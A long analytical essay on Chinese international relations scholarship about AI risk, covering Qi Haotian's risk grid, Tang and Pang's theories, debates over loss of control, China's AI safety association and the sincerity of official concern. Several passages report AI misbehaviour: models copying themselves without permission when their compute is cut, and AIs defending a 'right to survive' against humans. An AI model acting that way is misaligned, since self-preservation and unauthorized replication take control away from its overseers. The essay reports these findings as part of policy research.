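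In one group of proposals in her survey, Western researchers call for tracking advanced chips as inspectors track uranium. Su and Jia suggest something surprisingly similar, that regulators should control the key components that allow AI to spread rather than the finished product. They don't say which components they mean, or why controlling them would succeed where they expect export controls to fail.

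Su and Jia also say little about nuclear power stations. Hatz found a growing group of authors who borrow from reactor regulation, which requires operators to show that certain risks stay below a set level. In Chinese regulation, 核安全 usually means this kind of safety, while 核安保 covers theft and sabotage. Su and Jia use 核安全 broadly but argue mostly about weapons. Reactor-style rules need neither a scarce material nor a treaty between superpowers, so most of their objections don't apply. Their objection about "common ignorance" still does, because a developer can't show that a risk is low if nobody has thought of it yet.

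## Two theories from Peking University

Su and Jia argue that rivals struggle to cooperate over dangers that none of them can foresee. In the same 2025 issue of Peking University's journal, Qi Haotian builds a general theory on a similar idea, while Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun object to how their discipline builds theories.

In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi (2025) asks why the same countries compete over one use of AI and cooperate over another. He thinks a single scale running from competition to cooperation is too crude to explain this. The United States restricts chip exports to China, yet the two countries' presidents have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Washington also works far more closely on military AI with its Five Eyes intelligence partners, such as Britain and Australia, than with its other allies. It has had friction with Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea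 over chips and chipmaking machines.

### Qi's grid

Risk level (风险水平) is how much harm an application of AI could do. Weapons, power grids, medical diagnosis and sensitive personal data are higher-risk. Shopping recommendations, stock control and music apps are lower-risk because regulators or engineers can usually contain the damage. Some official schemes also include how likely the harm is, but Qi leaves this out because it overlaps with his other variable.

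That variable, risk identifiability (风险可识别度), is the likelihood that someone can detect a particular risk in advance. Engineers can often find a faulty algorithm, a data leak or a hardware failure early through testing and monitoring. Other risks appear only after years of use, or when a system meets unfamiliar surroundings or other AI systems. Qi's examples of these include slow changes in social ethics, complex military uses and software that advises decision-makers.

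When a danger is easy to identify, governments can agree on what might go wrong, or at least trust each other a little more, so they tend to cooperate. When it is hard to identify, each doubts the other's intentions or ability to manage the risk. The risk level affects how far they go in either direction. Qi sees no obvious connection between the level of a risk and how easy it is to identify, so he combines the two variables to get four kinds of relationship.

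| | Higher risk level | Lower risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to identify | Regulated prevention (监管防控): limited cooperation to avoid disaster, as with AI and nuclear weapons | Joint development (协同发展): active cooperation for mutual gain, as in smart factories |
| Harder to identify | Racing confrontation (竞赛对抗): a tendency towards conflict, as with cyberattack and autonomous weapons | Cautious separation (谨慎隔离): partial decoupling, as with AI's use of electricity |

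Qi's main case of regulated prevention is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, along with proposals for a hotline and for notifying other countries of AI incidents. He calls this "negative" cooperation because the two sides want to avoid a catastrophe rather than advance together. His civilian case is the agreement between the European Union and Japan on moving data across borders, which took effect in 2024. His examples of joint development are a Siemens digital factory in Nanjing and farming projects that use AI to predict pests or control irrigation.

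Qi puts AI-enabled cyber operations and lethal autonomous weapons in the racing cell. Both could start or widen a conflict if they went out of control. Every military programme he describes there is American. China appears mainly as the target of export controls, and DeepSeek as a shock that made Washington more determined to compete. His 2026 article for China-US Focus was more even-handed.

Qi uses electricity as an example of cautious separation. The International Energy Agency warned in early 2024 that AI could greatly increase power consumption, but governments have mostly dealt with this separately. Qi adds that cheaper models like DeepSeek's may not help, since people may use them so much more that total consumption rises. He puts entertainment in the same category because the European Union subsidises its own creative industries and regulates the recommendation algorithms of multinational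 companies.

The grid is simplest to apply when both sides agree on the level of risk. If they disagree about a risk that is easy to identify, the side that considers it minor wants to cooperate, while the other wants protection first. Qi's example is data security, which he says China and the European Union take more seriously than the United States does. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, and the two sides agreed on a replacement only after the United States improved its safeguards.

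States that disagree about a hard-to-identify risk take unequal precautions. American policy stresses keeping autonomous weapons controllable in confusing battle conditions, whereas Russia sees them as a "game changer" and resists international limits. Qi expects this difference to create suspicion and make accidental conflict more likely. He doesn't discuss the obvious temptation for the more careful side to relax its own precautions so as not to fall behind.

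### Moving cyberattack across the grid

An AI-enabled attack on a power grid has a high risk level because it could do enormous damage. Qi also treats it as hard to identify, which puts it in the racing cell. But earlier in the article, he lists external attack among the problems that testing and monitoring can identify.

The two statements are compatible if a cyberattack involves several risks. Engineers can test whether a model can find a flaw in a program and write code to exploit it, as researchers did when they had GLM 5.3 attack Firefox. The consequences of someone using the model on a real network are much harder to test. The malware might spread to hospitals, or the victim might blame the wrong country and retaliate.

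Without reliable tests of AI models' hacking ability, China and the United States each fear that the other may have a model able to shut down their power grid, and each has a strong reason to build one too. If both had such tests and ran them on every new model before release, they would know roughly which models are dangerous and what equipment is vulnerable. The case would stay in the high-risk column, because the possible damage would be as great as before, but it would move up from racing confrontation to regulated prevention. On Qi's theory, the two governments would then be more inclined to warn each other about dangerous models, report incidents and keep a channel open during an attack. They still wouldn't build hacking tools together, because joint development requires a low risk level.

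Qi expects moves of this kind as technology and data improve, and moves in the opposite direction when AI systems develop unexpected abilities. But better tests could also intensify the race. A government that finds its model can break into a rival's power grid has a useful weapon and may keep the result secret. Qi's definition doesn't specify who must be able to identify a risk, but cooperation requires both governments to identify it and to believe each other's reports.

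They also need some way to check promises. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe study arms control for technologies with both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily outsiders can distinguish the two uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into military and civilian life. AI hacking tools look like poor candidates for arms control on both counts, because a model that finds flaws for a company to repair can also find them for an attacker, and it runs in the same data centres for both. Two governments could agree completely about the danger and still be unable to tell whether the other was preparing an attack.

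Even so, not all Chinese experts see cyber risk as a reason to race. In *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance* (2026), Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and misuse by non-state actors as the main areas of global AI risk. Tests for criminal uses of AI might be the easiest to share, because neither government would have to reveal much about its own weapons.

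### Whether the grid explains its cases

Qi wants his variables to be measurable and calls identifiability the more objective of the two, but he gives no scale for it. In some cases he seems to have inferred identifiability from how governments behaved.

Nuclear command is the most serious example. Qi attributes the cooperation at Lima to how terrible a failure would be, which is a point about risk level. He doesn't show that the risks are easy to identify, and Ding and Jiang give good reasons to think they aren't, including the lack of data on nuclear crises. Qi also calls software that advises decision-makers hard to assess, and gives AI in command and control as an example of racing. By his own definitions, nuclear command probably belongs in the racing cell, which would make the Lima statement evidence against his theory.

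Electricity has the opposite problem. The risk looks fairly easy to identify, since operators can meter a data centre and the International Energy Agency had already published a forecast. A serious shortage would also hit the power grid, which Qi elsewhere treats as high-risk infrastructure. Qi seems to class the electricity risk as cautious separation mainly because countries are in fact handling it separately.

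If researchers infer identifiability from whether states cooperate, they can't use it to explain the cooperation. In a fair test, engineers who know nothing about the diplomacy would rate how identifiable each application is, and researchers would compare those ratings with the record of agreements. Vaynman and Volpe's question about telling military from civilian uses is easier to answer this way.

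Power and alliances also explain many of Qi's cases. The European Union, Japan and Canada were friendly before they cooperated on AI, and China and the United States were already rivals. His remark about the Five Eyes is an especially big problem for his theory. The risks of a military system are about as hard to identify in Britain as in China, but the United States works closely with Britain and tries to hold China back.

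The comparison within US-China relations is more favourable to Qi, because the same two rivals cooperate over nuclear command and race over other weapons. But this also has a simpler explanation, since each country can destroy the other with nuclear weapons. The Nanjing factory didn't come from an alliance either, though Siemens and its Chinese partners could both expect to make money from it.

Cai explains the mixture of rivalry and cooperation through power and interdependence. She argues that AI strengthens traditional power politics because great powers compete for technical resources, control of standards and influence over how people see events. AI also ties these powers together through supply chains, common dangers and an international community of engineers. She calls the result "symbiotic competition" (共生性竞争). The theory explains rather well why the two countries stop short of a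 complete break, but is less helpful for predicting whether they will cooperate on drones, data or hospital software.

Qi says that geopolitics and leaders' judgement matter as well as risk. His grid could be useful to negotiators even if it is a weak causal theory. When talks on a dangerous application are stuck, negotiators could ask whether a better test would let both sides see the problem.

### Risk in place of threat

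Qi accepts that governments' judgements of risk level depend partly on culture, institutions and power, a view he takes from an earlier theory by his colleagues Tang and Pang. *综合安全论* (2022) proposes their concept of "comprehensive security" (综合安全). It starts from the idea that people define security by its opposite, much as they define health by illness. Most international relations scholars have taken that opposite to be a threat, which has an identifiable source, an intention behind it and some urgency. Tang and Pang replace threat with risk, which requires no hostile intention and may lie far in the future.

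They reserve the English word "security" for protection that people organise collectively. But once risk replaces threat, an accident can be as much a security problem as an attack. This removes much of the distinction that Western writers on AI make between safety and security.

Treating security as a matter of risks rather than threats also changes what governments can achieve. They can try to eliminate a threat, but they can only manage a risk. Reducing one risk often means accepting more of another, so security includes choosing which risks to tolerate. Individuals and companies also usually feel a risk before the state does. A broken supply chain hurts firms first, and terrorism kills civilians without threatening a state's survival. Tang and Pang call the older approach "supply-side" security, provided from the top down, and theirs "demand-side" security, built from the bottom up.

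Tang and Pang think the traditional security dilemma weakens when a danger can't be clearly attributed to anyone, because states then have no rival to outmatch. But they see a new dilemma. Governments can present war as risk management, as Tang and Pang say the United States did in Iraq, which had shown no intention of attacking it. States also compete to discover and control risks, which makes the public less willing to tolerate those that remain, so people may feel less safe as their protection improves.

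This is a problem for Qi, who cites the 2022 article but expects better detection to bring governments together. Tests that uncover many new dangers in AI models might frighten people into demanding protection from foreign systems. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether governments blame each other for what the tests find.

Pang (2024) sharpens the disagreement in *反思与重构*, arguing that defining a risk means constructing it, so defining one is a political act from the beginning. She writes that by 2007 the UN's climate panel had largely settled the scientific argument over whether people were changing the climate, and governments then argued about who was responsible and who should pay. Peking University's project page *Global Risk Politics Theory Research* (2022) likewise says that global risk politics "revolves around the exercise of power in defining risks". If that is right,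 Qi can't treat identifiability as mostly technical. Researchers tend to find the risks they look for, and governments and companies decide which tests to fund.

Other Chinese scholars have begun to use this work. *全球风险社会的政治心理基础* (2024) takes up the distinction between risk and threat and tries to explain psychologically how people perceive global risks. A state grant for a project on predicting geopolitical risk funded both the comprehensive security article and Pang's, which is odd given the argument that risk isn't just an objective probability.

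### Human-like but not human

In their 2025 essay on AI, Tang and Pang turn from states' risks to the people missing from theories about states. International relations scholars treat countries like people with desires, fears and a wish to survive. But Tang and Pang say this imagined person calculates its interests and has no inner life. They call it a "point-mass person" (质点人), by analogy with the dimensionless objects of elementary physics.

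AI brings this imaginary creature uncomfortably close to reality. Engineers have built systems that optimise remarkably well, and now use feedback from imperfect people to make them behave more like humans. Tang and Pang conclude that their discipline was studying artificial agents long before modern AI, and that the states in its theories are often simpler than today's AI systems.

Tang and Pang describe human nature through *ren* and *zhi*. *Ren* (仁), or humaneness, is a general sympathy and concern for others. *Zhi* (智), usually translated as intelligence or wisdom, is the ability to judge what is fitting in a particular situation when no fixed rule gives the answer. People need both, because someone who wishes to do good still has to judge how. Tang and Pang illustrate *ren* with the philosopher Mencius's example of a child about to fall into a well. Anyone who saw this would feel alarm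 at once, without thinking of a reward or a good reputation.

AI can imitate part of *zhi*. It finds patterns in data and adapts its answers to a task, but Tang and Pang think it is clumsy at practical judgement. A driverless car facing a moral dilemma has no moral sense of its own and relies on what it has learned from people. They are even more doubtful about *ren*. A medical system may recommend the right treatment in kind words without feeling anything for the patient, and a lonely person can grow attached to a chatbot that does not return the attachment. So they call AI "human-like but not human" (类人而非人).

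They think the most important things AI lacks are free will and the capacity for moral self-improvement. Raising a language model's "temperature", a setting that makes its output more random, produces more varied answers but doesn't give it a will. Their argument doesn't fully support these claims. They mention philosophers on both sides of the debate about machine consciousness, then say that consciousness isn't the whole question. A reader who thinks that human choices also come from biology and experience will want a better reason for such a firm distinction between humans and AI.

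Tang and Pang's criticism of international relations doesn't depend on that line. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of modern realism, began with human nature but kept only the desire for power. Kenneth Waltz then dropped human nature and explained state behaviour by the structure of the international system. Alexander Wendt allowed states' identities to change, but Tang and Pang complain that his states are still abstractions. They even object to Robert Jervis, who studied leaders' misperceptions, because he treated these as departures from a rational ideal. Pang had already noted that Jervis came to call his neglect of emotion a major mistake.

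Waltz could reply that every theory leaves things out, and that a theory of the international system need not describe a president's conscience. To answer him, Tang and Pang need cases in which the individuals his theory leaves out changed the outcome. Their best case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which they credit people at sea and in the air who followed their own humaneness and judgement at critical moments. They don't name anyone, but the usual example is Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet officer who reportedly opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that American ships were harassing.

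If this account is right, a person in a nuclear command system may refuse to act, as well as checking a machine's accuracy. But people also bring hatred, pride and panic to a crisis. According to Pang's own 2024 article, anger makes people eager to act, careless of danger and convinced of their superiority. The essay on AI contains much less about such emotions. A leader angry enough to start a war might do better with a calm adviser, even an artificial one.

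Tang and Pang want scholars to judge world politics by how it affects individuals, and to consider conflicts within a decision-maker's mind as well as missing information about a rival. They also want the discipline to study AI's existential risks, by which they mean the loss of human character as well as physical extinction. People who let software choose what they read, what they buy and whom they know may gradually lose the habit of choosing. Tang and Pang warn that deterrence and balancing, which they think rest on the inhuman model, will create more serious dangers, but they don't offer an alternative defence policy.

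Qi's grid is the kind of theory Tang and Pang criticize. Its actors respond mainly to two properties of a technology, and although they can perceive risk differently, the grid doesn't treat a leader's conscience as a separate factor. This makes the grid easier to apply than Tang and Pang's programme, which gives no method for observing a foreign minister's *ren*.

### A Chinese school?

Chinese scholars have wanted an international relations theory of their own since at least 1987, when participants at a Shanghai conference called for one. Xiong, Peterson and Braumoeller (2024), in *Reconceptualizing International Order*, review four of the best-known theories that resulted. Yan Xuetong's moral realism adds political morality to the realist concern with power. Qin Yaqing's relationalism holds that relationships shape what states want and who they are. Zhao Tingyang develops the ancient idea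 of Tianxia, "all under heaven", into a world order that excludes nobody. Ren Xiao and other Shanghai scholars argue for symbiosis among different actors. Many people call this kind of work the Chinese school, though Yan wants theories that apply everywhere.

According to E-International Relations' *Rethinking Chinese School of IR from the Perspective of Strategic Essentialism*, Qin names three sources for such a school: Tianxia and the old tributary system, communist revolutionary thought and practice, and the experience of reform and opening up. Qi's grid doesn't clearly draw on any of them. He cites Xi Jinping and a Chinese framework for AI safety, but also EU law, American policy and much Western research on risk. Scholars outside China could use the grid without adopting a Chinese view of world order.

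Qi has also worked on a national project distinct from the Chinese school. In *立足中国，面向世界*, Tang, Yu and Qi (2022) call for a discipline of national security studies "with Chinese characteristics", based on the holistic national security concept. In *国家安全系统理论刍议*, Qi (2023) interprets that concept through the science of complex adaptive systems and warns against seeking absolute security. This project starts from official doctrine and much of the Chinese school starts from ancient philosophy, but the grid does not depend on either.

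Tang and Pang look more like members of the school, because they take their main terms from Confucian thought. *Reappraising the Chinese School of International Relations* (Hwang, 2021) explains that Yan's ideal of "humane authority" also has benevolence (*ren*) at its core. A state with this authority leads by example, and others follow voluntarily. But Yan also treats morality as a way for a state to pursue its interests and win support. Tang and Pang don't discuss Yan, Qin or Zhao, but they would presumably say that Yan applies *ren* to the state and still leaves out the person.

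They also rely heavily on Western philosophy, and say that Confucian and Greek thinkers broadly agree about human nature. They use Aristotle to explain practical judgement. The essay's vocabulary comes from Confucius and Mencius, but its most important distinction, between people and AI, is based largely on free will and perfectibility, which they introduce through Rousseau.

Hwang accuses the Chinese school of "mimicking" Western theory by giving Chinese names to realist power, liberal cosmopolitanism and constructivist relations. Hwang still defends the school because imitation can change the original ideas and weaken Western dominance. Tang and Pang could be defended in a similar way. Western critics attacked the idea of the rational actor long before Tang and Pang did, but an attack based on Mencius may persuade Chinese colleagues who would ignore another imported theory.

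Xiong and colleagues give a better reason not to look for a purely Chinese theory. The scholars they review share a social and intellectual setting but learned much of their discipline from the West and kept some Western assumptions, including a focus on the state. Qi also keeps governments at the centre of most of his cases, though his definition of the subject includes companies. Tang and Pang want to give up the focus on the state, so they disagree with much of the Chinese school as well as with Waltz.

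## Loss of human control over advanced AI

Pang's claim that defining a risk is a political act bears on the central worry in Western AI safety writing, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, discusses the politics of such warnings in a newspaper essay, *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025). In July 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Shanghai that AI might soon surpass people and threaten their survival. Dong writes that experts from several countries nodded gravely, but that the world always goes back to competing after such conferences. She asks why even survival can't unite humanity if the threat is truly existential.

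She argues that governments and companies now compete to define the risk. Scientists can measure a nuclear weapon's blast and radiation, and they have temperature records for climate change. But nobody can convince everyone which danger from AI is greatest: mass unemployment, discrimination by algorithms, a takeover by superintelligence or something people haven't thought of yet. Each government or company can therefore promote the danger it is best placed to manage.

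Dong thinks American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthy AI, building on its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety "a global public good", a phrase that challenges Western dominance. Companies likewise pick safety benchmarks on which they do well. In her view, people now choose a story about risk first and then look for technical threats that fit it, and they compete to have their own definition of risk accepted as scientific consensus.

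Dong doesn't dismiss the dangers, and she still wants technical research, safeguards and contingency plans. She thinks a single global framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and prefers "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different rules and learn from one another's results. In her view, this turns the contest over definitions into a "collective learning process".

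She is fairer than many writers on this subject, because she treats China's language as a bid for influence too. But her American example was out of date. Seven months earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). An administration determined to win the AI race would have had good reason to keep talking about existential risk if such talk served American power so well.

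Learning from rival experiments also requires countries to survive the failed ones. If one country's rules on hiring algorithms work badly, its neighbours can avoid the mistake, but they may not get that chance if a system escapes human control in one country. Dong's proposal therefore suits most AI risks better than it suits the loss of control Hinton was talking about.

### Losing control of a machine or of a crisis

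International relations scholars tend to mention Hinton's scenario briefly and then discuss how states would react to a failure. The CISS collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains several examples. In it, Sun Chenghao lists loss of control over advanced systems among the technical risks that China and the United States share, along with models that nobody can interpret or that make things up. He hopes that listing shared dangers will help the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers".

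Xiao Qian reports that experts from both countries discuss loss of control in their unofficial dialogues, though she again gives more attention to cyberattacks and biological risks. Like Cai and Dai, she worries that one government may mistake another's malfunction for a deliberate attack. A fairly ordinary technical failure could then start a crisis, even without superintelligence.

Qi Haotian's article on military AI, in the same collection, uses the phrase similarly. He fears that combat could become too fast for commanders to control, turning an isolated incident into a war. Li Yan of CICIR uses both senses. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, she warned in 2025 that people might lose control of self-learning systems, and that great powers might misjudge each other until their confrontation became uncontrollable.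 The Chinese word 失控 (*shikong*) can describe either a machine or a crisis that is out of control. Tang and Pang's existential risks extend beyond both senses to include the loss of human character.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai is unusual in writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across many fields. He argues that nobody knows which technical path leads to AGI, when it will arrive or what it will do to society, so governments can't leave it to the market. He says the United States relies on a few companies to advance models, which brings quick breakthroughs but concentrates the risks. China spreads AI through industry and infrastructure under state coordination, which he considers more stable and controllable, though its breakthroughs are harder to predict.

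Lu uses "controllable" to mean that the state can steer the technology and manage its social effects. He doesn't ask whether a system more capable than its operators would obey them. A well-coordinated state could own such a system and still be unable to correct it.

### Warnings from computer scientists

Chinese computer scientists are often much blunter. Andrew Yao told a 2024 conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, in remarks that Singer and colleagues quote. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements, but MIRI is an American advocacy group looking for encouraging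 examples.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on a Substack newsletter, gives a more critical account of three other scientists. One is Huang Tiejun, chair of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who wrote about a machine "superbrain" in 2015. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. He later said people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear.

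Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety should improve as fast as capability, forming a 45-degree line when the two are plotted against each other. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines neared human intelligence, but had already lost it while robots were still rudimentary. He was referring to the unreliability of neural networks, not a takeover. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so Dong's point about professional interests applies to him.

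These scientists see the danger in the AI system itself and can sometimes test for it. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory put 21 language models in situations that might lead them to copy themselves without permission, such as a cut in their computing resources. Over half showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it identifies a behaviour that engineers can measure and reduce. International relations scholars have no comparable way to study the problem, which may be one reason they return so quickly to misjudgement and rivalry.

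### Comparing American and Chinese statements

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared public statements by experts and officials in the two countries. They searched in Chinese for 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence), then used the results to find further terms, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They prioritized officials and senior academics who might advise them. Their search for American statements was similar but focused on policymakers and on evidence given to government bodies.

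The same fears about losing control of AI appear in both China and the United States. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable, would be catastrophic by default. Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist, warned that AI systems defending their own "right to survive" might fight human beings. Yoshua Bengio told the US Senate that loss of control could emerge within a few years. A Chinese standard told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people or copy themselves, but the clearest difference was that it also policed political content.

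Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say they did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. Their method can therefore show that influential people in both countries say such things, but not how common the view is. They describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority. Someone who searched only for dismissals of these risks could probably produce an equally impressive list from either country.

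The Chinese experts they quote by name are computer scientists and engineers, not international relations scholars. Several of the American warnings come from members of Congress. So the comparison is partly between Chinese scientists and American politicians, and it offers little evidence about the scholars who study the rivalry between the two countries.

Private conversations could correct some of this bias. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a six-day trip on which they raised loss of control at forums in Shanghai and Beijing and in side meetings with researchers, officials and company representatives. The trip convinced them that there was a basis for structured dialogue. But they had gone to argue for common cause on this risk, and the people who agreed to meet them were probably more receptive than average.

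### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

China had not announced an AI safety institute when Wasil and Durgin wrote. In February 2025 it introduced its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which brings together technical experts such as Yao and policy experts such as Xue Lan. Fu Ying does not appear on its website, but she announced it in Paris and in a newspaper article. She connects the people who worry about runaway AI to CISS and its talks with Brookings.

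Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and read hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports to find out what the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) does. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its main job seems to be representing China abroad. In mid-2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Britain's AI safety institute, by contrast, started with an annual budget of £50 million and over 100 staff, and it tests models itself. Some of CnAISDA's members also test models, including for whether they would help someone make dangerous chemicals.

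The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may be meant to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. The document the association presented in Paris also differs slightly between the two languages. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, whereas the Chinese version calls for early warning without mentioning thresholds. A threshold is a firmer commitment because it sets the point at which everyone has to act. But the Chinese text keeps the reference to risks to human survival, so the organisers did not reserve that language for foreign readers.

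### The World Internet Conference report

Zeng Yi also led the writing of a document that sets out a possible international response. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University presented it in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference, an annual event that China's internet regulator organises. According to China Daily (2025), the document covers four challenges: preventing global risks, balancing countries' different needs, coordinating the many parties involved, and overcoming geopolitical and ideological obstacles. Contributors came from Chinese companies and laboratories and from universities in Britain, Germany, Russia and Brazil, but the writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions.

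In the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and their contributors want states to agree to guard against "AI technology running out of human control". They propose a system for monitoring the most advanced models, with joint cross-border tests and shared risk indicators. They also want states to be able to act together quickly in an emergency to suspend dangerous research, restrict the spread of a technology or halt its deployment.

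They also give a good reply to Dong, although they don't mention her. They argue that a gap in one country's regulation could endanger everyone. They call this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. So, at least for loss of control, separate national experiments would be only as safe as the weakest of them.

Their evidence is less helpful. They cite a rise in documented AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, but more than 60% of these incidents concern reliability and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. The rise shows that AI causes more trouble as more people use it, but it is not evidence of whether anyone is likely to lose control of a future system.

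The report criticises export controls as zero-sum but also recommends international rules for computing power, data and open-source algorithms to reduce misuse at its source. These positions are compatible if the objection is to the United States setting restrictions alone, although a UN-centred body that restricted computing power would still have to deny it to some users.

### Agreement on tools, disagreement on urgency

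Western researchers would recognise most of these proposals. Human control has been part of Chinese policy language since at least September 2021, when an expert committee at the science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control". The Carnegie Endowment describes this as the first hint of frontier AI safety in Chinese policy, but also as soft law that may not reflect the leadership's views. Support for joint testing appears in the World Internet Conference report and in the CISS collection.

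Emergency response is another shared idea, but existing Chinese rules apply it mainly to dangers other than loss of control. In September 2025 a national standards body published guidelines that divide AI incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. Concordia AI found no mention of loss of control in them. A company that followed the guidelines would still have a response team and a way to alert regulators, and could use both if it lost control of a model.

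Experts in the two countries also differ less on how likely loss of control is than the usual contrast suggests. In late 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over AGI "medium-low priority" because it would be extremely severe but was unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

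Western experts disagree far more with one another. Axios reports that Hinton puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–20% and the researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun considers it less likely than nuclear war. Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses.

CAICT and many Western safety researchers disagree mainly about how to respond to a low short-term probability of losing control of AI. CAICT recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Bengio, by contrast, argued before the Senate that waiting for problems to appear could be extremely harmful, because people may have only a few chances to get superhuman AI right. Huang has estimated that AGI will arrive around 2045, and someone who believes that can reasonably deal with fraud and data leaks first. The argument for waiting is weaker if AGI is a few years away, since nobody knows how long the safety research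 will take.

Chinese authors also tend to trust the state more. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at CASS, wants a law that lets the State Council suspend the development or use of AI systems that might threaten human survival. Western scientists have asked for something similar, and Yao and Bengio have both signed statements calling for red lines that would force developers to shut a system down. But Western writers often see governments as part of the problem because governments are racing their rivals. Zhou recognizes that the state could abuse its power and wants strict conditions for any suspension. Even so, a government that plans to lead the world in AI will be reluctant to use its power to suspend it.

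The suspicion that warnings about AI risk serve incumbents is strongest when the warnings concern open models. To a Chinese developer, such a warning can sound like an attempt to protect an American company's business. Fu Ying publicly disagreed with Bengio about open models in 2025, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find, even if it also makes misuse easier. But her argument, like Su and Jia's, suits Chinese companies just as well, and neither side's motives are evidence of how dangerous the models are.

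### Is the concern sincere?

The best evidence that the scientists are sincere is that they give the same warnings to Chinese audiences. Most of the speeches and articles by Huang, Zhou and Zhang in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* are in Chinese, and many had purely Chinese audiences. In February 2026 Zeng wrote in People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, that it was better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. He added that the usual way of teaching a model human values, by training it on people's feedback, would probably fail with superintelligence. China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), but if the warnings were meant only to mislead foreigners, there would be little reason to publish them in Chinese.

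Some of them also expressed these views before there was much to gain from doing so. Huang's article on the superbrain came out eight years before the first international AI safety summit. Zhou's laboratory spends money and researchers' time on safety, which is harder to fake than a speech. Huang's record is weaker here. He has called for as much effort on AI's risks as on its development, but his academy produces little safety research.

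The government's sincerity is much harder to judge. Singer and colleagues thought in 2025 that it backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Officials at the World Internet Conference largely ignored the subject of Zeng's report, and Concordia AI found that the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. CAICT acknowledged that Chinese safety tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, and less on extreme risks, than foreign tests do.

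Official signals became stronger in 2026. In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping used the word 失控 ("loss of control") about AI. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments from a Stanford project, calls this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She doubts that he means what Western alignment researchers mean. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech had suggested a broader idea of control that includes preserving human judgement and power. Lu Xiaomeng of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Beijing takes the subject more seriously because Chinese models are now close to the frontier, though she leaves open whether the change is opportunistic.

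Her explanation can hold even if everyone is sincere. A government has little reason to worry about losing control of advanced AI systems until its own companies might build them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that in July 2025 Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned publicly that AI capable of repeatedly improving itself could escape control. So at least one of the leadership's advisers takes the danger seriously. By early 2026 a major state-backed testing body had added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports, and in September the AI regulator drew attention to loss of control.

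These steps require very little sacrifice from the government. The evidence would be much stronger if a regulator held back a competitive Chinese model for failing a loss-of-control test, especially when American companies were about to release something similar.

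## Unequal access to AI as a security risk

Western AI safety discourse is mostly about the harm advanced AI could do once built. Many Chinese international relations scholars see a further danger for countries that can neither build AI nor buy it freely. They argue that a state without access to AI loses power and then control over its own affairs, and that this divide makes the world less stable. They call it the "intelligence divide" (智能鸿沟), after the digital divide between people with and without the internet.

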